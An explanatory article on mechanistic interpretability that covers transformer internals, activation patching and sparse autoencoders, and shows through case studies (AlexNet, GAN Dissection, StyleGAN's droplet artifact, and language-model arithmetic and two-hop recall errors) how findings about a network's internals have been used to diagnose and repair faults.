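# Using knowledge of an AI model's internal mechanisms to debug, tune and redesign it

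## What does it mean to understand a model's mechanism, and what could an engineer do with it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations a neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs. The developers of a modern AI model design its training, but they don't write the procedure the finished model follows. Training produces that procedure as billions of numbers, and the model works even though mostly nobody understands them. Researchers try to reverse-engineer the numbers, much as a programmer might work out what a compiled program does without its source code.

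*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as tighter control or a better network design. By that standard, a correct description that helps nobody predict or change anything is not yet understanding. Prediction interests scientists and safety auditors, but people who build models care more about the other practical goals.

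### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are common fragments and often whole words, and at each position it predicts the next token. Its raw output is a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that researchers use to study models' internals, gives a simple example with GPT-2 small. This 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 is a common test subject in the field. In the prompt, John and Mary go to the store, and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". As the next token, "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, while "John" gets 15.35 and 4.54%. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the logits. Each extra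 unit multiplies that ratio by about 2.7, so a difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John".

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are numbers it computes each time it runs. If an engineer changes a parameter, the change affects every later run, while a change to an activation affects only the current run unless the software that serves the model applies it every time.

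At each token position the transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer ℓ like this:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream after attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Because each step is an addition, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every component's output. The step from that vector to the logits is close to linear, so researchers can split a logit into the contributions of individual components, although the model wasn't designed for this.

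Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer.

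The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on one position at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. This computation is easier to understand one neuron at a time. Each neuron has one row of W₁, which determines how strongly it activates, and one column of W₂, the fixed vector it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation.

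The architecture defines a model's heads and neurons, but researchers have to find its features. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the concept's presence and causally affect behaviour related to it. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. For the John-and-Mary task, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small. Together, these heads identify the names in the sentence, detect which one occurs twice, and make the model more likely to output the other.

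### Information that is present and information that the model uses

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that when a model processes the prompt "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry many pieces of information at once, including that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence concerns a location. Finding this information in the activations doesn't show which of it produces the answer "Rome".

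A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. It shows only whether the activations contain information about that property. A probe trained to tell English prompts from Italian ones would very likely succeed, but even if it were 99% accurate, the model could still ignore the prompt's language when it picks its answer.

To show that a model uses a component, a researcher has to intervene on it. A blunt way to do this is ablation, where the researcher sets the component's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and sees what gets worse. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* ablates one first-layer head of GPT-2 small, and the model's prediction error on a sample sentence rises from 3.999 to 4.117. This shows that the head affects the model's predictions but not how, because ablation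 removes everything the head was carrying.

Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that differs in some chosen respect. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. If this restores the clean answer, that activation carried the difference between the prompts. The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre tests whether the activation carries the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian tests whether it carries the language.

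The TransformerLens notebook supplies numbers for a worked example. In the clean prompt Mary gives away the milk, so the right answer is "John". In the corrupted prompt John gives it away, as in the sentence above. The score is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". It is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, a gap of 7.014. After a patch, the share of the gap recovered is:

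(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The two prompts differ in a single token, the giver's name. If the researcher overwrites the residual stream at that token before the first layer, the corrupted run becomes the clean run. The score returns to 4.276 and the share is 7.014 / 7.014 = 1. A patch at any other position before the first layer changes nothing, so the share is 0. Patches in later layers are more informative. If one brought the score to 2.0, a made-up figure, the share would be (2.0 + 2.738) / 7.014, or about 0.68. In the notebook, patching every layer and position in turn shows that the relevant information stays at the giver's name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final token.

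The ratio is useful, but it is not a true percentage because it can be negative. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), patches to late MLP layers had negative recovery because the copied output widened the gap. The ratio is also meaningless when the gap in the denominator is tiny. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a paper on how models count characters, uses only prompt pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.5, and avoiding tiny gaps is a good reason to do so.

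Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. If two heads can each do a job alone, breaking one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who stops there will conclude that neither matters. When researchers ablate the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, backup heads start doing the same work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. An engineer who switches off a faulty component may also find that other components take over its work.

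Even the choice of how to corrupt the prompt can change the result. Zhang and Nanda studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, by either adding random noise to the subject's tokens or swapping the subject for a similar one. The peak effect in the MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model into internal states that never occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping. Anyone who plans to edit a model at "the layer where the fact is stored" should check which method located that layer.

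Patching every component of a large model takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that this method can miss effects when attention is saturated, meaning that the attention weights are so close to 0 or 1 that a small change barely moves them.

### Features, words and graphs

Patching requires choosing what to patch, and whole layers or heads are coarse units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides finer ones. It is a second network that learns to approximate an activation vector x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half computes feature strengths f = g(W(x − b) + c), where g sets most of them to zero. Its second half rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts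 on which it is active. The rebuilt vector never exactly matches x, and the difference, called the error term, is unlabeled.

Lenses translate intermediate activations into words. The simplest applies the model's final step, which produces logits, to an earlier layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which brings out concepts that a model is poised to put into words even if they never appear in its output. It averages, over many token positions, how small changes in an activation affect later computation. Some positions add mostly noise to that average, so *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) fitted separate averages to clusters of similar activations and got more reliable readings. To learn whether the model relies on a concept in its answer, an engineer still has to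 change that concept in the activations and check whether the answer changes.

Attribution graphs are meant to show how features combine. Anthropic (2025) described the approach as finding the features, then describing the circuits through which they interact. In the graph for a given prompt, the nodes are features and the edges are their estimated influences on each other. To compute these influences, researchers usually replace the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones that give the same results on that one prompt. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers have to confirm by intervening on the original model.

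Steering is the most direct tool. A researcher adds a vector, such as the direction of a feature, to the activations and observes how the model's behaviour changes. This is both a causal test and a rough way to control the model.

### Dictionaries or neurons?

Sparse autoencoders are popular because researchers believe neurons are a bad unit of analysis. Early researchers kept finding neurons that respond to unrelated things, most famously one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that barely interfere with one another. Each neuron then takes part in many features. If that is right, a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, has to separate the features before anyone can interpret the first. *Characterizing interference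 weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic's interpretability researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, starts from this view and treats each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context.

In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its founding evidence. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to find some of that evidence in 2019. The essay treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". It estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, though part of the difference surely comes from how interpretability was measured. Cammarata presents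 the essay as a working hypothesis and concedes that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as "one thing".

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written in an Anthropic fellowship programme, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns the Gospel writer John. Judged only by what activates it, this neuron would seem to represent two unrelated concepts. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

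The circuit experiments in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) are stronger evidence than labels, which are partly a matter of taste. Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could still make a verb agree with its subject, with every other unit held at its average value. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost matched the full model. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs over neurons partly because they measured the MLP's output, after the neurons' contributions have merged. Measuring the neurons before that point gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

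However, a small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. The prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 open models. Within each of the four families of models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000, which is too many for a person to read in a diagram.

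The evidence from 2026 has moved towards neurons as the unit of analysis, but it hasn't settled whether superposition is real. An engineer doesn't need to worry much about that question, because the choice of unit has practical consequences either way. Neurons are part of the model, so an engineer can make a repair by editing their weights directly, whereas a repair based on a dictionary feature inherits the errors of the second network that the feature belongs to. However, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) found that although neurons steer behaviour about as well as trained methods do, they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

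### From a finding to a decision

If a team knows which components of a model produce an unwanted behaviour, it can use that knowledge first to diagnose the fault. A model that gives a wrong answer may lack the fact, or may have it and fail to retrieve it, and more training data is a sensible remedy only when the fact is missing. The team might also repair the fault directly by switching off an attention head or editing a weight. If it prefers to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of data, it could restrict the changes to the parameters involved in the behaviour.

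Knowledge of mechanisms could also inform decisions made earlier in a model's development. Engineers might use activations to predict what a model will learn from a dataset before training on it, or to provide a training signal that outputs alone can't give. A mechanism that recurs across models may also be a reason to change the architecture. One example is attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a head's attention although they carry little relevant information.

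None of this follows automatically. Barez and colleagues stress that even a mechanism with solid causal evidence behind it doesn't guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, and that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. There is also a more ordinary problem. Engineers fix models by trial and error all the time, and it is easy to attach a mechanistic story to a fix afterwards. A claim that understanding improved a model should therefore face four tests:

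1. The finding came before the fix.
2. The fix follows from the finding.
3. The fix beats one made without the finding.
4. The model's other abilities stay intact.

An explanation found after the fix can be true and useful, but it did not produce the improvement. The second test identifies cases where a team studies a model's internals and then makes a change it could have justified without that study. A good check is whether a different finding would have led to a different fix.

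The third needs a fair baseline, such as ordinary fine-tuning, a better prompt or a randomly chosen set of parameters, with as much effort spent on tuning it. Without that comparison, a successful fix shows only that the fault was fixable. The fourth guards against repairs that damage the model more generally. Few components serve only one purpose, so changing one to remove a fault can also impair other abilities. A model that can barely produce any output would still pass a test that checks only whether it has stopped giving a particular harmful answer.

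## What did the first successes, in image models, look like?

Researchers were looking inside image models to improve them before anyone called the work mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues trace modern work on network internals to a study of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%, against about 26% for the runner-up. Nobody had a clear idea why AlexNet worked so well or how to improve it. That study and two later ones on image generators are simple cases of finding a fault inside a network and changing something in response. Their results on the four tests are mixed.

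### AlexNet's first layer

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is called a feature map, and the number of pixels the filter moves between positions is its stride. AlexNet's first layer uses filters of 11×11 pixels and a stride of 4.

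First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can view them as small pictures. For deeper layers, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran the network backwards from a single activation:

1. Feed in an image, choose one activation in a layer and set the layer's other activations to zero.
2. Undo max-pooling, the step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, by putting each value back where it came from. The forward run records those positions.
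3. Set negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
4. Apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, and repeat down to the pixels.

The result is a picture of the image structure that produced the activation. For AlexNet, the pictures revealed two problems. The first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies (fine detail and broad patches) but little in between, and the second layer showed aliasing.

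*Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes aliasing as high-frequency signals turning into completely different ones after sampling. If a filter's response rises and falls once every 5 pixels, sampling it every 4 pixels gives the same values as sampling a pattern that repeats every 20 pixels, so later layers can't distinguish the two. They can if the network samples every 2 pixels.

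Zeiler and Fergus cut the stride from 4 to 2 and the filters from 11×11 to 7×7. The new features were cleaner, and fewer of them were "dead". Top-1 error fell from 40.5% in their replication of AlexNet to 38.4%. Top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

They say the finding came first, and the smaller stride follows directly from it. The link between missing middle frequencies and smaller filters is less direct, and they don't explain it. It is also hard to tell how much each change contributed to the gain, because no experiment separates them from two others. The new model used a stride of 2 in the second layer as well, and it had full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had sparse ones because its makers had split it across two GPUs. Adding more feature maps to the middle layers, a simpler change that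 required no diagnosis, reduced the error from 16.5% to 16.0%.

The two networks being compared also used different amounts of computation. Halving the stride gives four times as many filter positions, so even with smaller filters the first layer does about 1.6 times as many multiplications. The fix therefore passes the first two tests but lacks a proper baseline for the third. The fourth is of little concern, because the gain was in accuracy across all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

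Later researchers found problems with the pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reported that the method gives no sharp, recognisable structure in the higher layers of a network without max-pooling. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) showed that the method largely recovers parts of the input image, whichever class the network is predicting. Neither criticism weakens this diagnosis much, because it concerned the first two layers and did not depend on class.

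Other teams adopted the change quickly. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014) built one of its three networks around the smaller stride and filter, and the more accurate of the two models in *OverFeat* (2013) also used 7×7 filters at stride 2. But other models soon surpassed the improved AlexNet. The published version of Zeiler and Fergus's paper lists test errors of 14.8% for their best combination of models, 13.5% for a rival that relied on data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and 11.7% for the winner of the 2013 contest.

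According to *Take it in your stride* (2017), among AlexNet's successors, GoogLeNet and ResNet kept large filters with a stride above 1, while VGG used small filters at stride 1, and none of their designers gave a clear mathematical reason for the choice. Aliasing also remained a problem. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) added smoothing filters at selected points in ResNet-50 and raised its top-1 accuracy from 76.49% to 77.47%. Smoothing every convolutional layer lowered accuracy to as little as 61.00%, because it also removed fine detail that the network uses.

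### Switching off faulty units in an image generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Progressive GAN, a well-known example from 2018, produced many convincing pictures and many with obvious defects. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) labelled its output by hand in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* and found defects in about 17% of church images, 39% of face images and 41% of bedroom images.

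In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of the generator that caused artifacts in its images. They treated each of the 512 feature maps in one layer as a unit. For each unit, they looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most, and flagged the unit if those images had noticeable artifacts. Finding 20 such units typically took 10 minutes. They then set those 20 units to zero, without retraining the model.

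They scored the result with Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's activations on generated and real images; lower is better. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off.

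The first two tests are easy here because the finding is a list of units and the repair is to switch them off. The random control is also a real baseline, but a weak one, since it only rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would help. The choice of images is a larger problem. Bau and colleagues computed FID on 10,000 images that strongly activated the flagged units, so the 16-point drop describes the images most likely to have the fault, not the generator's average output. They also wrote that the edited network beats state-of-the-art GANs, which a comparison of one network with edited copies of itself can't establish. On side effects, they showed examples in which clean areas stayed the same but gave no score for ordinary images.

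They also had an automatic version, which ranks each unit by the FID of the images that activate it most. Half of its top 20 units were among the 20 that people had flagged. Tousi and colleagues later tested this version on 1,000 defective images from each of three generators:

| FID of defective images | Churches | Bedrooms | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 46.95 | 61.17 | 36.16 |
| Random units off | 53.43 | 67.46 | 42.10 |
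| Automatically chosen units off | 40.66 | 48.48 | 44.37 |
| Tousi and colleagues' best method | 23.96 | 40.71 | 34.71 |

On faces, the automatic repair gave worse results than leaving the generator alone or switching off random units. Part of the reason, according to Tousi and colleagues, is that one kind of defect usually involves several units, and a ranked list can miss some of them. Switching off more units shrinks a stain in the sky but also damages the trees and the church. Their own method uses a classifier trained on hand-labelled defects to weaken units across several layers, and it did better on all three generators. But people still judged roughly half of the corrected images defective, and the method sometimes removed a person's glasses along with the defect.

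Progressive GAN's developers found that giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of images improved the results. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues later found that this change also raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%. That increase may well be part of why the change worked, but the developers made the change without knowing about it.

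The NVIDIA group behind Progressive GAN soon replaced it with StyleGAN. The repair doesn't transfer directly to the next version, StyleGAN2, because its filters change from image to image. Tousi and colleagues had to choose the units separately for each image, and FID on 100 defective faces fell only from 117.91 to 113.08.

### The droplets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN turns its random input into a "style", which rescales the feature maps in each layer of the generator. Just before the rescaling, a step called instance normalisation subtracts each feature map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Most StyleGAN images contained a blob that looked like a water droplet. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, found the blob in the feature maps even when it was hard to see in the picture. It first appeared at a resolution of about 64×64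 and grew stronger in later layers. This was odd, because a discriminator should easily learn to detect such a regular flaw, and training should then remove it.

They traced the droplet to the normalisation. Dividing every map by its own standard deviation destroys information about how strong one map is relative to another. The generator gets around this by producing a large spike in the map, which is the droplet. In a hypothetical 64×64 map whose values have a standard deviation of 1, changing one value to 640 raises the standard deviation of the whole map to about 10. Normalisation then shrinks everything except the spike to a tenth of its usual size. By varying the spike, the generator can control the strength of the signal in the rest of the map.

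When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared, which shows what caused them but doesn't fully explain their function. Better evidence for that comes from the perhaps 0.1% of images in which the droplet failed to form. In the published example, the facial features became too strong in the next layers, several stray droplets followed, and the picture was badly corrupted. The generator depended on the droplet, so a repair in the style of *GAN Dissection*, switching off whatever produces it, would probably have ruined the images.

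Simply deleting the normalisation removed the droplets and slightly improved FID. But a style can amplify a feature map tenfold or more, and with nothing to counteract this, users lose the ability to mix styles at different scales. Karras and colleagues wanted to keep that control. Their replacement, weight demodulation, works on the filters instead of the feature maps. If wᵢⱼₖ is the weight from input map i to output map j at position k in the filter, and sᵢ is the style's scale for input map i, then:

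w′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · wᵢⱼₖ

w″ᵢⱼₖ = w′ᵢⱼₖ / √(Σᵢₖ (w′ᵢⱼₖ)² + ε)

The first line applies the style. The second divides by the standard deviation the output would have if the inputs were independent and had a standard deviation of 1. A tiny ε prevents division by zero. This expected standard deviation depends on the weights and the style but not on the contents of the map, so a spike no longer changes the scale of anything else. The droplets went away and style mixing still worked.

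The quality score hardly noticed. Each row below adds one change to the row above, and lower is better:

| Version | FID, faces | FID, cars |
|---|---|---|
| Original StyleGAN | 4.40 | 3.27 |
| + weight demodulation | 4.39 | 3.04 |
| + less frequent regularisation | 4.38 | 2.83 |
| + smoother response to the input | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| + new architecture, no progressive growing | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| + larger networks (StyleGAN2) | 2.84 | 2.32 |

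On faces, removing a defect that affected nearly every image improved FID by only 0.01. On cars, the gain was 0.23, but the next change, meant only to save computation, improved FID by 0.21, so it would be unwise to read much into either gain. On faces, precision (the share of generated images that resemble the training data) fell from 0.721 to 0.702, while recall (the share of the training data that the generator can produce) rose from 0.399 to 0.425. Karras and colleagues consider that a good trade, because users can later exchange recall for precision but not the reverse.

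FID relies on a classifier that responds more to texture than to shape, and Karras and colleagues show pairs of generators with the same FID but clearly different image quality. Anyone judging the redesign by FID alone would have concluded that it did almost nothing. As a repair, it passes all four tests if the third is judged by droplets and control over styles rather than by FID.

The change in the last row of the table also came from examining the network's internals. Karras and colleagues measured how much each resolution contributed to the final picture and found that the 1024×1024 layers did little more than sharpen a 512×512 image. They suspected a lack of capacity and doubled the number of feature maps in the higher-resolution layers, which improved FID on faces by 0.47. However, enlarging the original StyleGAN improved FID by 0.42. The diagnosis was probably right, but trying a bigger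 network without it would have given most of the benefit.

Their explanation for another fault was incomplete. In StyleGAN's videos, teeth and eyes stuck to fixed places while the face moved. Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, which trains the generator on small images first and adds layers for larger ones. They dropped it, but the sticking remained in StyleGAN2. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), the paper that introduced StyleGAN3, found that aliasing was giving the network unintended information about position on the screen. The redesigned generator fixed the sticking, but it only matched StyleGAN2's FID and needed slightly more computation. *StyleGAN-XL* (2022) then brought back progressive growing, with precautions against aliasing, and lost little of StyleGAN3's smooth motion.

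Demodulation turned out to be unnecessary. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed all of StyleGAN2's special features, including demodulation, and used a better training objective and a modern network without normalisation layers. Their generator reached an FID of 2.75 on 256×256 faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. By then, diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, had replaced GANs for most image generation.

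### Why these faults were tractable

All three faults were visible. Researchers could see a droplet or a smeared church without a benchmark, and they could see AlexNet's aliasing once they had a picture of the second layer. They could also see whether a repair had worked, which mattered a great deal for the droplets because the score barely reflected the repair.

The researchers also had few possible causes to check. AlexNet had eight layers, and only the first took samples four pixels apart. Bau and colleagues had 512 units to inspect in one layer. The droplet appeared in every feature map from a certain resolution onward, which suggested that it came from an operation they all shared rather than a particular set of weights. Once Karras and colleagues knew what the spike did, they could remove the need for it. Researchers took the same approach years later when they added extra tokens to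 vision transformers.

Finally, testing each guess took little compute. Zeiler and Fergus trained their model in 12 days on one GPU, and Bau and colleagues didn't retrain theirs at all. StyleGAN2's face model took nine days to train on eight GPUs. But searching for the right changes took far more compute than any single trial. The whole StyleGAN2 project used about 51 years of single-GPU time, and the final face model accounted for less than three months of that.

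## How is a wrong answer traced to its cause inside a language model?

Zeiler and Fergus could see AlexNet's aliasing in a picture of its second layer. A language model's mistakes are harder to place. The sentence "9.11 is larger than 9.8" is plainly wrong, but nothing in it indicates which of the model's billions of parameters are to blame. Researchers who want to find out mostly follow some version of this procedure:

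1. Reproduce the error, preferably on many prompts of the same kind.
2. Build a matched prompt that differs as little as possible but gets a right answer.
3. Rank the model's components by their estimated effect on the difference.
4. Change the top-ranked components and see whether the answer changes as predicted.
5. Test the explanation on prompts that played no part in finding it.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, 2025) carried out most of these steps on an odd fault in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer.

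The wrong answer had three possible explanations. The harmful sentence might change which answer the model represents as correct, the model might select the right answer and then flip it in a late layer, or something might prevent the model from selecting the right answer at all. A feature that normally marks the correct answer was still stronger on that answer in 93% of cases, which counts against the first explanation. The attention heads that normally carry the correct letter forward no longer attended to it reliably, which rules out a late flip.

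The remaining explanation was interference with attention. One feature, active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative, combined with features for harmful content to lower the heads' attention scores. Steering against that feature brought accuracy back to 93%. The explanation also fits the size of the drop. Accuracy had fallen to 48.1%, about what guessing gives on two-choice questions, as one would expect if both answers received similar attention. A model that consistently withheld the right answer would have scored near 0%.

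The explanation is incomplete, though, because weakening the harm feature on the correct answer should also have fixed the problem, and it didn't do so consistently. The 93% comes from the same 129 questions that Goel and colleagues used for the diagnosis, so the fifth step is missing. Few developers would want this repair, since it makes the model more helpful to people who announce bad intentions.

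It is easy to overstate a diagnosis at the fourth step. If changing a component corrects an answer, the component can affect that answer, but it may not have caused the error, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The evidence is stronger if the component behaves differently in the failing prompt and the matched one, and stronger still if copying its value from the failing prompt into the matched one reproduces the error there.

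### Neurons for dates and Bible verses

In October 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are active on a prompt. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to describe every neuron in that Llama model, and Monitor uses those descriptions. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Monitor groups active neurons with similar descriptions, and the user can switch off a group and run the prompt again.

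Transluce's best-known example was a model's claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The active neurons included groups related to dates and Bible verses, so the model may have been treating the numbers as dates or verses. September 11 comes after September 8, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce suppressed these neurons, the model got more comparisons of this kind right.

A commenter on *Introducing Transluce, a Letter from the Founders* used the tool the same way on a letter-counting error. Asked how many r's are in "berry", the model answered zero. The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two.

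These are good hypotheses, and few people would have thought of rupees without the tool. But suppressing the neurons shows only that they can change the answer. A comparison of two numbers has only two likely answers, so almost any change that disturbs the wrong answer has a fair chance of producing the right one. To show that the date and verse neurons in particular caused the error, one would want to suppress the same number of other active neurons and find that this helps less.

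Later work suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same model's answer depended on the layout of the prompt. The model got the answer wrong when the prompt put the question after "Q:" and the answer after "A:", but right when a plain question was followed by "Answer:". The numbers are identical in both prompts, so an explanation based only on what the numbers resemble can't account for the difference.

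Sandoval then patched activations from the working layout into the failing one. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 corrected the answer, while copying that of layer 9 or 11 did not. The reverse patch, from the failing layout into the working one, reproduced the error. These results are stronger evidence than suppression because they show that the difference between the two layouts passes through that point.

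The paper's broader claims are much weaker. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the trials repeated one prompt at temperature 0, where the model should give the same output every time, so they amount to roughly one observation. Only two of five number pairs produced the error, and the patch fixed 9.8 versus 9.11 but failed on 10.9 versus 10.11. Sandoval also concludes that even-numbered heads compare numbers and odd-numbered ones don't. Head numbers are just labels, so a real split between even and odd heads would be a strange coincidence, and a single pair of numbers is too little evidence for one.

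Sandoval starts from another explanation, by Levy and Geva, that language models represent a number as a string of digits instead of a quantity. None of these experiments distinguishes this explanation from the one involving dates and verses. They also don't show whether newer models make the mistake, because Sandoval's 2025 tests used the same 2024 model as Transluce's.

### When the first step comes too late

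Some questions require two lookups. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied why models fail at this even when they can do each step separately.

The researchers built 82,020 such two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each of six models, they removed questions that the model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it also gave "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of Imagine is". From each model's remaining wrong answers, they sampled between 202 and 595 cases where the model answered each step correctly on its own. This rules out the most obvious explanation, that the model lacks one of the facts.

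The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find where the model resolves each step. It copies an activation into an unrelated prompt that lists names with short descriptions, and the model continues the list. If the model then describes John Lennon, the activation encoded him. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the first step appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the final answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong.

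Biran and colleagues propose that a transformer can answer wrongly because it runs its layers once, in order, and different layers hold different facts. If "John Lennon" emerges only after the layers that could supply his spouse have run, the model can no longer use them. To test this, they used back-patching: they saved an activation from a later layer, then reran the same prompt with it inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This gave the model a second chance to use those layers.

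| Model | Average layer of first step, right answers | Average layer of first step, wrong answers | Failures that some back-patch corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

The results in the last column, for patches at the end of the first step, are less impressive than they look because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of a later and an earlier layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and the pair that works for one question may not work for the next. Right answers stayed right 100% of the time by the same rule, so that figure doesn't show that back-patching is harmless. A more convincing test would choose the two layers in advance and try them on new questions.

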